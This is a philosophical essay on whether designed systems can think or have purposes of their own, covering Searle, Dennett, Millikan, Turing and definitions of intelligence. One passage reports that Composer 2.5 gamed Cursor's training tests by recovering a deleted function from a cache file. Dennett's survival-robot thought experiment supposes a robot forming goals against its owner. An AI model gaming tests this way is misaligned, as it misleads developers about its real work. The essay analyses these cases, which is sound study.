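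The argument has three premises: programs work on symbols by their form alone, thoughts have meaning, and handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning. The room is supposed to make the third premise obvious. If all three are true, no program can produce a mind merely by running.

Searle's argument does not depend on the computer being made of silicon. In his Chinese room story, a man, who is made of living tissue, runs the program, and Searle denied that this produces any understanding of Chinese. He also accepted that a machine made by people could think if, for example, it had a nervous system sufficiently like ours. He thought that brains produce minds through their particular causal powers, and he left open whether other materials might have those powers too.

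The usual answer, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, as a neuron is one part of a brain, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the entire system but still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that his head would then hold two sets of abilities, and that the set that answers in Chinese is not available to him when he speaks English.

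The story also makes the work seem much smaller than it would be. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token. A man who did one multiplication a second for each parameter, without sleeping, would need more than 1,500 years to produce one token. Our sense that nothing in the room understands may come from picturing one man with a few sheets of paper. But slowness does not give symbols meaning, so the amount of work weakens this intuition without showing that it is wrong.

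Olson raises another difficulty for the systems reply. If there is thinking, something must be doing it, but "system" can refer to almost anything. If the thinker is the computer itself, then running the right program for an hour makes a piece of metal and plastic intelligent for an hour. If the thinker could move to another machine by data transfer, it can't be hardware, because hardware doesn't move that way. Olson thinks the best available answer is that the hardware thinks, though this isn't easy to accept. The difficulty doesn't show that computers can't think, and he notes that similar puzzles arise about people and their bodies.

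Searle also argued that we have no more reason to expect a computer simulation of thinking to think than to expect a simulated rainstorm to drench us. Whether a simulation does the real thing depends on what is being simulated. Rain has to be water to make anyone wet, but a computer that simulates adding 7 and 5 really adds them and gets 12. Rapaport's Bach program likewise writes real music.

Games show why the material sometimes doesn't matter. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, describes a solitaire in which the player jumps pegs over one another on a board and removes each peg that is jumped. The game could also be played with marbles, or with two baskets and 33 marked dominoes, one for each hole. One basket holds the dominoes for filled holes and the other holds those for empty holes. Switching the right three dominoes between baskets has exactly the effect of a jump. Someone who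 solves the domino puzzle has also solved the peg puzzle, because every position and move in one has a counterpart in the other.

Much problem solving resembles arithmetic and solitaire in this respect. If a program finds a valid proof or repairs a piece of software, the proof is valid and the software works, whatever the program runs on. The comparison with a storm is a stronger objection to claims that a program understands, and strongest against claims that it feels, because we don't know whether understanding and feeling consist in carrying out the right steps.

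### Replacing a brain piece by piece

A different argument starts with a brain that certainly thinks. Suppose surgeons replace one of your neurons with an electronic device that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so your speech and behaviour don't change. The surgeons then replace the rest of your neurons one by one. If only living tissue can think, your thinking must have either stopped suddenly at some neuron or faded gradually, while you continued to say that you felt fine. Zenon Pylyshyn put a version of this to Searle in 1980, and David Chalmers developed it in the 1990s as an argument about consciousness. Chalmers found it very implausible that someone could be so wrong about their own experience while reasoning normally.

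Searle was prepared to accept the implausible outcome that experience might shrink away while the person went on saying the same words. Others deny that the replacement is possible. A neuron is a living cell that also responds to hormones, changes its connections and exchanges chemicals with the cells around it, and a device that did all this might have to be nearly a living cell itself. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells (the brain's cells other than neurons), hormones and the spread of signalling molecules among the things that a faithful emulation might need. Nobody knows yet which of these the electronic device would have to copy.

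Even if the argument succeeds, it gives little support to claims about language models. The brain in the argument keeps its human organisation at every step, and only its material changes. A language model differs from a human brain in both organisation and material, so someone could accept that the rebuilt brain thinks and still doubt that the model does.

### Life and consciousness

The strongest recent argument that living tissue matters is about consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He takes the term "biological naturalism" from Searle, but puts more weight on life itself. A program can be separated from the computer that runs it, but what a brain's cells do can't be cleanly separated from what they are. Brains also constantly predict and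 regulate the state of the body to keep it alive, and Seth thinks conscious experience grows out of this.

He considers conscious machines unlikely on the present course of AI but does not rule them out. He finds them more plausible if systems become more like brains or living things. He treats intelligence and consciousness as different things, so a machine could be intelligent without being conscious. A language model, for example, could solve a hard problem in mathematics without having any subjective experience.

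If Seth is right, a culture that plays Pong badly may be a better candidate for experience than a model that can prove theorems. David Haussler of the UC Santa Cruz team says that replacing computers with laboratory-grown brain tissue would raise serious ethical issues, especially if the tissue were human. So the material may well matter for how people should treat a system, even if it doesn't affect whether the system can balance a pole.

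### Material as a guide to what is artificial

In practice, the substrate account is usually right to judge whether a system is artificial by what it is made of, because the AI products in common use are electronic and every known computer was made by people. The account fails when engineers build systems from neurons instead of silicon.

Material affects what people can do with a system. Cortical Labs' equipment can keep neurons alive for up to six months, according to Scientific American. A language model's parameters last as long as someone keeps the file, and anyone who has the file can copy it, which affects the risks. Haugeland also thought electronics mattered for practical reasons. For him, the crucial issue in AI was "not protoplasm versus semiconductor" but whether people had designed and specified the product in terms of a computational structure, and electronics was simply the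 easier way to manufacture such a product.

This is a better reason than living tissue to put the Pong player in a different category from a chatbot. People made both on purpose, so both are artificial. But engineers can write down every multiplication a chatbot performs, even if they can't explain what most of them contribute, whereas nobody specified what the neurons in the dish compute.

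## Whether a designed thing can have a mind of its own

Searle accepted that a machine made by people might think, provided it had the causal powers of a brain. A broader objection holds that no artifact can think, whatever it is made of, because somebody designed it. If this objection is right, "artificial intelligence" is a contradiction in terms.

Ron Chrisley describes this view in *Philosophical foundations of artificial consciousness* (2008), where he examines the common pessimism about conscious machines. Havlík quotes him in *The naturalness of artificial intelligence from the evolutionary perspective*: because we design the machine, "any purpose, meaning or intentionality in the system is not its own". The argument has four steps:

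1. Anything intelligent is autonomous, meaning that it has purposes of its own.
2. An artifact's purposes are its maker's.
3. So an artifact has no purposes of its own.
4. So no artifact is intelligent.

Whether intelligence requires autonomy depends on what one means by intelligence. Something with a mind of its own presumably has purposes of its own, but solving problems seems to demand less. A wartime codebreaker shows intelligence in breaking messages even though superiors choose which ones to work on. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung separates agency into several dimensions: how far a system directs its behaviour at goals, how autonomous it is, whether it can affect its surroundings directly, whether it plans far ahead and whether it acts for reasons. A system could then pursue a goal with great skill while having no say in what the goal is. So if designers choose a machine's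 goals, that shows at most that the machine has no mind of its own. It could still solve hard problems, as today's models do.

### Derived and original intentionality

The claim that an artifact's purposes are its maker's usually comes with a view about meaning. Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the way one thing can be about another, as a weather report is about rain. Intentionality is derived if a thing is about something only because people use it or intend it that way, and original if the thing has it in its own right. The words on a shopping list are about milk because the shopper wrote them to remember it. The shopper's thought of milk does not seem to need anyone else to give it meaning.

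Artifacts look like clear cases of derived intentionality. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, finds the following line of thought persuasive but says that it is "not really an argument". An encyclopedia contains information only because people made it for their own use. If someone loads it into a computer that answers typed questions, some users may think they are talking to a person, but the system is still a tool, and people gave it its only goal, answering correctly. A chess computer's goal of beating its opponent looks more independent, and some of its internal states are about the position on the board, yet it still seems to be only our toy.

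Dennett's main example is the part of an American drinks machine that checks coins. When a US quarter goes in, the device enters a state that we can read as "this is a quarter". It sometimes enters the same state for a metal slug, which we call a mistake only because its owners want quarters. Suppose somebody moves the machine to Panama. For years American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as US quarters, so the device accepts them too. There, balboas are the right coins and US quarters count as slugs. The state now means "this is a quarter-balboa", though nothing inside the machine has changed. He adds that it matters how the machine got there. If the local drinks company chose it because it could detect balboas, it is a balboa detector from the first coin, but if it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing.

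Searle and the philosopher Jerry Fodor would accept this account of the drinks machine, since they think an artifact's states have no meaning of their own, but they deny that the account applies to people. They hold that if Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse, there is a fact about what he thinks, regardless of how anyone interprets or uses him.

### The survival machine

Dennett then asks the reader to design a robot. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for more than four hundred years, and you can't rely on your descendants to provide them. You could build a fixed installation in a good spot, but it couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for energy.

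You will be asleep and unable to steer, so the robot has to make its own plans as circumstances change. If other people have had the same idea, it must also compete with their robots for fuel and water and judge when an alliance is worth the risk. To do this, it will almost certainly need to monitor its internal states and be able to report on them. It will also form secondary goals, some of which may take a century to carry out and some of which may be bad for you. Another robot may even persuade yours to stop protecting you and serve a different mission.

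If an artifact's purposes are always its maker's, this robot only seems to plan and decide. Dennett points out that people are in the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines that evolution built to carry genes into the future. On this description, people exist because their ancestors' bodies were good at preserving genes, much as the robot exists because you wanted to preserve yourself. Yet people make plans that do nothing for their genes, such as entering a monastery. If the robot's origin makes its intentionality derived, ours is derived too. We still have minds of our own, so derived intentionality doesn't prevent a thing from having one.

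The claim that an artifact's purposes are "its maker's" is ambiguous. It can mean that the purposes came from the maker or that they still belong to the maker. A couple may have a daughter because they want somebody to take over the farm. She owes her existence to that purpose, but if she grows up wanting to play the violin, then playing the violin is her purpose, even if her parents still want her to run the farm. The contradiction argument requires that the robot's purposes still belong to its maker, but being designed shows only where those purposes came from.

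Dennett supposes that the robot can plan, learn and report on its own states, but he has not shown that it thinks. A doubter may say that it only simulates these things, but then needs a reason other than the robot's having a maker. The Chinese room argument is one such reason, and Dennett does not rebut it with the survival machine.

### Whether natural selection is a designer

The comparison between people and the robot depends on natural selection being enough like a designer, and Fodor thinks it is nothing like one. His *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings* (London Review of Books, 2007) takes up an example from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. In the basilica of San Marco in Venice, the arches under the domes leave roughly triangular spaces between them, called spandrels. An architect had the dome in mind, so we can say that the arches are there to hold it up and that the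 spandrels merely came with them. Similarly, we can ask a dog breeder which traits they are breeding for. Because natural selection has no mind, Fodor doubts that there is any fact about which of two traits it favoured when they always go together, such as a polar bear's being white and its matching its surroundings.

Fodor's earlier paper *Deconstructing Dennett Darwin* (1996) argued, against Dennett's book on Darwin, that the intentionality of minds is quite different from anything evolution supplies. Dennett agrees that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. When he writes of what "Mother Nature" had in mind, he means the reasons why some designs survived and others didn't. In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* he calls natural selection "a tinker, not an ideal engineer".

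But this seems to support the critic. The robot got its purpose from you, but we didn't get ours from anyone, because the process that produced us had no intentions to pass on. If so, our intentionality is original after all, unlike the robot's.

In the London Review of Books' *Letters* (2007), one of Fodor's colleagues answered the puzzle about paired traits. Two traits may occur together while only one contributes to the reproductive advantage. A polar bear on dark rock would be just as white but easy to see, so matching its surroundings is what helps it hunt. This can be true without a designer having it in mind. Likewise, a heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping keeps the animal alive.

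The critic's main point still stands, since a cause of survival is not an intention, but it supports the contradiction argument less than it first seems to. If our minds came from a process that had no purposes, then things can come to have purposes without receiving them from anyone. Dennett's answer to Fodor in *Granny versus mother nature* centres on this idea that meaning can arise "by incremental steps, out of the meaningless". Someone who accepts this about people has to explain why it couldn't also happen in a thing that has a maker. Suppose a robot exactly like yours had evolved on another planet without any engineer. It would be strange if that robot had purposes of its own and yours had none merely because you had hopes for it, since parents' hopes don't stop their children from having purposes of their own.

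In a passage that Havlík quotes, Haugeland suggested that whether a thing's intentionality is original may depend more on "active, rational engagement" than on whether the thing is natural or artificial. This seems right, and it shifts the dispute to what the system does and how it came to do it.

### Lovelace's objection and the child machine

An older objection is that a machine can only follow orders. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never completed, could not originate anything: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) agrees with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark was fair to the evidence she had but did not rule out a machine that learned.

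Some people took Lovelace to mean that a machine can never surprise us. Turing replied that machines surprised him frequently, often because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought people who raised this objection mistakenly assumed that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. If that were true, there would be no merit in working things out. He also asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by a teacher.

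Turing's more constructive reply was to propose a machine that nobody would have to program in full. He estimated that writing a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation would take about sixty people fifty years, if they never had to throw anything away. He thought it would be quicker to write a program like a child's mind and educate it. The first attempt would probably fail, so experimenters would try many versions and keep the ones that learned well. Turing compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a way to correct it.

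Turing taught a simple machine "a few things" by reward and punishment, but he saw that this method could not be enough. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. If a child had to learn a poem by guessing its text and was hit for every wrong guess, learning it would take a great many blows. The teacher therefore also needs a language in which to tell the pupil things. Developers of language models have a similar reason for starting with pretraining, which supplies far more information than a score does.

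Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The same is true of the people who train language models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine does only what we know how to order it to do. The philosopher Ned Block argued that if programmers had stored every answer in advance, the intelligence in the answers would be theirs, but nobody stored the answers that a trained network gives.

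Lovelace's defenders can still make the narrower claim that people decide what counts as a good result, even though a trained machine may produce results nobody foresaw. Turing himself compared the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. To find out whether a trained machine can have purposes of its own, we therefore need to know what training leaves in it.

### Swampman

Several philosophers think that what a state means depends on its history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by chance, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and appears to carry on with his work. Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise the friends, because it had never met them, and that its words would mean nothing, because it had not learned them from dealings with the things they are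 about. This is consistent with his remark about the friend who hatched from an egg, because that friend, unlike Swampman, would have had years of dealings with the world.

Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, argues that a thing's history is part of what makes it a thinker. When we have seen a creature act sensibly a few times, she notes, we expect it to go on doing so. She compares this to seeing a small part of a sheet of paper, where the ink marks resemble the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. We can expect the rest of the sheet to resemble the rest of Stockholm if somebody drew it as a map, but not if the marks got there by accident. In the same way, she argues, a few sensible acts are a sign of more to come only if the creature has a design for acting sensibly, and natural selection or something it produced must have supplied that design. She concludes, "An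 intentional system IS a designed system."

If Millikan is right, the contradiction argument is backwards, because only designed things can have minds. Her "design" includes the work of natural selection as well as that of engineers, so this doesn't mean that every mind needs a maker.

Her reasoning supports predictions about how a thing will behave better than it supports claims about what the thing is. If Swampman talked sensibly for ten years, we would have good reason to expect it to continue, however it began. By then it would also have a history of its own. Olson's more cautious principle is that things with the same physical properties, surroundings and history have the same mental properties. This leaves open whether Swampman thinks, since its history differs from Davidson's.

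The accidental copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a scrambled disk, imagined earlier, is a digital version of Swampman. If meaning depends on history, the copy would mean nothing by its answers, while the trained model might mean something by the same answers. On this view, the way engineers produced the model is a reason to think it could mean something.

### What training gives a network

Training provides a history in which some changes last because they worked. Millikan mentions learning, along with natural selection, as a process that can determine what a state is for. It is harder to say what a language model's states are for, and the same difficulty arises with animals.

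A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. The signal from its eye is mistaken if it means "fly" but correct if it means "small dark moving thing". Dennett thinks that where history supports both readings equally well, no further fact determines which is right. Millikan accepts some vagueness but thinks it stays within fairly narrow limits. The same question arises for whatever pattern of activity in a language model goes with the word "Paris". Pretraining strengthened that pattern because it helped to predict text. It may represent the city, since text about Paris depends on what the city is like, or only the kinds of passage in which the word occurs. The training history by itself seems compatible with both.

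Reinforcement learning can separate what a model has learned to do from what its makers wanted. When Composer 2.5 recovered part of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, it did something that the tests could reward but Cursor's engineers didn't want. The drinks machine in Panama acquired a new function because its new owners had a new purpose for it, whereas nobody at Cursor intended the model to find cache files. Cursor did choose the tests, so one can argue that the model was still serving a badly specified human goal. But if a maker's purposes include whatever its methods happen to produce, saying that an artifact's purposes are its maker's is no longer informative.

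Fred Dretske, another philosopher whom Dennett criticises, gave a reason to take learned functions seriously. After hearing about the survival machine, he wrote to Dennett that we could in principle create "an artifact that acquired original intentionality", but not one that had it at the moment of creation. Engineers assign the functions they build into a machine, but if it learns from its surroundings it can acquire functions that nobody assigned. Fodor objected that this account requires a moment when learning stops and meaning becomes fixed, and that nothing marks this moment. The objection is a good one for animals, but language models have something close to such a marker, because developers end the training and the parameters then normally stay the same. A larger problem for applying Dretske's idea to these models is that people choose both the training text and the scoring, so it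 is unclear to what extent they have in effect assigned the functions a model learns.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that current systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". This fits a program that someone wrote by hand. People program a trained network's scoring rule, but not the tendencies the network develops, as Cursor's engineers discovered.

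Their conclusion may still be right, because having a function is not the same as having an aim. A heart's function is to pump blood, but it doesn't want to. Millikan points out that tortoises are built in a smart way, with shells to hide in, without being very smart themselves. For her, real rationality involves responding to many different situations in many different ways that promote the animal's interests. Composer 2.5 showed some of that variety in the different ways it got round Cursor's exercise. But it is hard to say what interest of the model's this served, since a high score does nothing for it once training is over. Training can give a network functions that nobody intended, but there is much less reason to think it has given any network aims of its own.

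### Nine cases compared

People tend to call a thing artificial if someone made it on purpose, if it isn't made of living tissue, or if someone planned in detail how it would work. Only the first makes a thing artificial in the sense used here. The table scores nine cases on all three criteria.

| Case | Origin: did people make it on purpose? | Material: is it something other than living tissue? | Design: did people specify how it works? |
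|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | yes | yes | yes |
| Chess program written by hand | yes | yes | yes |
| Chess program trained by self-play | yes | yes | partly |
| Language model | yes | yes | partly |
| Brain emulation | yes | yes | no |
| Corporation | yes | partly | partly |
| Neurons on a chip | yes | partly | partly |
| Dog | partly | no | no |
| Child conceived by IVF | no | no | no |

Some of these scores need explaining. In self-play, a program learns by playing against itself, so people write the rules of the game and the training method but not the strategy. A brain emulation's design would come from evolution. A corporation consists of people as well as documents and computers. Its founders write a charter, but many of its working habits develop without anyone deciding on them.

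Dog breeders know fairly well what animal they want, but not the biology that produces it. In the London Review of Books, Fodor cites the biologist Lyudmila Trut, who reasoned that breeding animals for tameness also changes their hormones and brain chemistry, and that this could affect many other traits. Parents and doctors specify even less about a child conceived by IVF than breeders do about a dog.

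The encyclopedia and the handwritten chess program are artificial in all three respects, as were most machines people knew before the rise of machine learning. This may explain why it seems natural to infer that if people made a machine, they also put in everything it does. The contradiction argument is most convincing for such machines. It is weaker for a language model or a self-play program, because the makers did not specify most of what those systems learned.

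People made seven of the nine cases on purpose. These range from an encyclopedia, which nobody thinks has a mind, to a brain emulation that would remember the childhood of the person it was copied from. So the fact that something is artificial is very weak evidence about whether it has a mind. How much of it people specified is better evidence of whose ideas it uses, but doesn't measure its intelligence. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, even though IBM's engineers wrote most of it by hand.

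## Knowledge and intelligence told apart

Deep Blue played chess better than any person alive but could do nothing else. A reference library holds more facts than any person but can't play chess. Whether either is intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence, which experts have never agreed on. Chollet (2019) notes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that when researchers asked two dozen prominent psychologists to define intelligence in 1986, their answers all differed somewhat.

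Four well-known definitions of intelligence differ on what separates it from knowledge. A library, a search engine and a language model are useful test cases because anyone can use any of them to find the boiling point of ethanol.

### Success in many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In this definition, an agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions. An environment responds to those actions with new information and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing.

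In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and a player guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If both coins keep landing heads, an intelligent player will suspect that they are biased and start guessing two.

A library can't guess how many heads will come up when coins are tossed. A search engine given the query "How many heads?" before every toss will keep returning pages about coin tossing, regardless of earlier results. A language model can start by guessing one head and switch to two when the earlier results suggest it.

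Legg and Hutter turn their definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where Σ means adding up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and that pays out a total reward of at most 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, between 0 and 1.
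- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so it is small for simple environments.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20, so their weights are about one thousandth and one millionth. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simpler environment and 0 in the other has a weighted total over 900 times that of an agent that scores 0 in the simpler one and a perfect 1 in the other.

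Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complicated one. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions, takes the action that looks best 90 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The crude learner would lose to Deep Blue at chess, but it can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment.

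The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Anyone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a more complicated formula also fits all four and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter admit an odd consequence of the weights, which is that people, whose brains are specialised for handling what their senses deliver, might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Nobody can check this, because no program can compute K for every environment, so the formula defines intelligence but can't yet be used to test for it.

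A library would score slightly above zero on Legg and Hutter's formula, since some environments give a reward whatever the agent does. They discuss libraries when they consider a 1921 definition of intelligence that included "knowledge possessed", and they reply that information is merely data unless something can use it effectively for a number of purposes. A search engine would score little better than a library, but a language model would score far higher than either because it can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words. Having learned from human writing would not lower its score, since the formula has no term for where an agent's abilities came from.

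### Learning new skills efficiently

Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, thinks it is a mistake to ignore the source of an ability when judging intelligence, because developers can make a program succeed by building in the answers, as Deep Blue's engineers largely did, or by giving it unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the team game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

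We admire a strong human chess player's mind because the player must have learned chess, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn much else. This inference doesn't work for a machine that reached the same skill in another way. Chollet says that if an engineer solves a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes the solution as a program, the program is "no more intelligent than the ink and paper" of a written proof, because the intelligence was in the engineer's thinking.

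He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system ends up doing the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the final task differs from what the system's training and starting state already cover. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. If a quick learner needs ten lessons to grasp something and a slow one needs a hundred, the quick learner's experience includes only the first ten lessons, while the slow learner's includes all hundred. The full formula averages the results over a chosen range of tasks and gives more weight to the tasks we value.

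Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about which tasks a measure of intelligence should cover. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, which is general enough to help a person swim, climb and play basketball, but doesn't extend to the surface of Venus. People are very good at finding a short route through a few dozen points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. So Chollet thinks that measuring intelligence over all possible tasks makes no sense, and that AI should be measured on human tasks.

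By his definition, a library has no intelligence, because it doesn't get better at anything when a librarian adds a book. A search engine that indexes a new page can then find that page, but it hardly gets better at finding others.

With a language model, we first have to decide what is doing the learning. In Chollet's scheme, the learner is the training procedure, and the finished network is only its output. A procedure that needs 33 trillion tokens is a very inefficient learner. But a finished model can also learn during a conversation. If a user explains the rules of a newly invented card game, the model can play it. In this case the model is the learner, and its priors include whatever it learned from human text that helps with the game.

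Chollet designed a series of puzzle tests, ARC-AGI, to measure this kind of learning. The puzzles require only knowledge that he thinks people are born with, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the rules. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. It also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the foundation revised five of its metrics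 after launch. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, also with the software that preserved reasoning.

These scores are good evidence that language models can now learn unfamiliar skills quickly, but they aren't measurements by Chollet's formula. The number of actions reflects only experience during the game, while the formula also divides by priors, and nobody knows how much of what Astra had learned in training was relevant. Chollet wrote in 2019 that developers should not use such a test to compare people with a system that starts with more knowledge than the test assumes. The human testers probably had some relevant knowledge too, from playing other video games.

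*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also raises the worry that the tests may measure a knack for one class of puzzle. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Chollet would not object much, since he presents his definition as useful and not as the only true one.

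### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell thought the word "intelligence" covers two things. Fluid intelligence is a general ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence is the knowledge and skill a person has acquired. Finishing a crossword takes mostly crystallized intelligence, while getting a strange washing machine to work without the manual takes mostly fluid intelligence. Legg and Hutter explain that an adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but usually has less crystallized intelligence because of having fewer years of experience.

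In people, knowledge and intelligence are evidence of each other. Somebody with a large vocabulary had to learn it, often by working out what words meant from how others used them, so vocabulary questions are useful in intelligence tests. But Legg and Hutter point out that most standard tests check what people know and can solve at the time, and so may underrate someone who learns fast but had little schooling. The same kind of test is more likely to overrate the intelligence of a machine that has read much of what people have written.

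In *Defining intelligence* (2024), Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai propose keeping the word "intelligence" for the capacity to reach goals that are new to the system. In their terms, a system that does well on the kind of problem it trained for shows achievement, or expertise if it does very well. They argue that the usual training of AI systems mostly produces achievement, and that the usual tests mostly measure it.

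If they are right, what a test measures depends on the test-taker's preparation as well as the questions. A bar exam tests achievement in a law graduate who has spent months on past papers, or in a model that trained on them. Someone who had never studied law but received the statutes on the morning of the exam would need a good deal of fluid intelligence to pass. Testers therefore need to know what a model trained on, which companies seldom disclose in full.

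By Cattell's distinction, a library doesn't even have crystallized intelligence, because that includes being able to use what one has learned, and a shelf of French dictionaries can't speak French. A search engine has one narrow skill, matching queries to pages. A language model can translate a letter into French and not just list the words, so it has crystallized intelligence, and over a wider range of subjects than any person.

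Its fluid intelligence is harder to judge. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two ARC-AGI tests as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", meaning that the solver gets a puzzle and doesn't have to explore. Faisal reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the annual competition rose from 24.03 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. But competitors build their systems for these puzzles, so some of that rise is what Gignac and Szodorai would call achievement.

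### Doing more with less

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) separate intelligence from capability in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. A calculator is very capable and contains efficient methods for many kinds of arithmetic, but it can't notice that two of its methods are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. Physicists, by contrast, found that the inverse square law, by which an effect falls to a quarter when the distance doubles, applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. This kind of intelligence, which Krakauer and colleagues sum up as "less is more", let them explain more with fewer ideas.

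Understanding also saves effort in learning. In one experiment, monkeys and people learned to pair arbitrary symbols, and had to infer the context that determined the right pairing. Both could learn this through trial and error, and a similar pattern of activity formed in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. People could also develop this pattern within minutes after a spoken explanation, which monkeys could not.

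On this definition, a library may hold the inverse square law, but someone has to see where it applies. A search engine can find the pages on gravity and those on sound without detecting that the same law applies to both. Krakauer and colleagues think language models also show capability rather than intelligence, because the models do more by using ever more parameters and text. They wrote that nobody had yet shown a language model reorganising itself after an instruction as people do.

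The ARC-AGI-3 results came out a year later and count somewhat against them. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track and planning ahead. That looks like doing more with less, although the run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000.

Researchers disagree about whether intelligence depends on the resources used. Legg and Hutter say it does not. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This seems right for brain size and electricity use, but it is less convincing for the number of ideas used. If one student solves ten problems with a single principle and another has memorised ten separate methods, the first is more likely to solve an eleventh problem.

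| What the definition counts | Library | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in many environments | almost none | very little | high for tasks that people can put into words |
| Efficient learning | none | almost none | poor in training, often good within a task |
| Crystallized intelligence | only a record of other people's | one narrow skill | very high |
| Fluid intelligence | none | none | disputed, with rising test scores |
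| Doing more with less | none | none | some signs of it, at high cost |

The unevenness of the last column fits Dumouchel's (2019) view, in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise*, that intelligence is a cluster of abilities and that no single scale could rank people and machines overall. He says comparisons are always "local and partial". But none of the definitions treats stored knowledge by itself, such as a library's, as intelligence. None of them excludes a language model just because it learned from human writing either, although under Chollet's definition, tasks that its training prepared it for count less.

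### Knowledge without a knower

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *Objective Knowledge* (1972) that knowledge can exist without a knower. On this view, a library can contain knowledge even if it isn't intelligent, though this may seem odd because knowing is something that people do. Besides physical things and states of mind, Popper recognised a third realm of theories, problems and arguments. People create these, but they have properties that nobody chose and that may go unnoticed for centuries, such as which numbers are prime.

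He supported this with a thought experiment in which a disaster destroys all machines and tools, along with everyone's memory of how to make and use them. If the libraries and people's ability to learn from books survive, civilisation could recover after much suffering. If the libraries are destroyed too, recovery would take thousands of years. People are equally able to learn in both cases, so the difference must be due to what was in the books.

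Popper also gave an example with no readers, which addresses the objection that the books help only because somebody survives to read them. A computer calculates and prints tables of logarithms that nobody ever opens. Each figure is still correct or incorrect. This seems a good reason to say that the tables contain knowledge, though nobody would say they know any mathematics.

Knowledge in Popper's sense can be stored in a network's parameters, as it can in a book. Two people may therefore agree that a language model contains much of humanity's knowledge and still disagree about whether anything in the model knows it.

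### Otto's notebook

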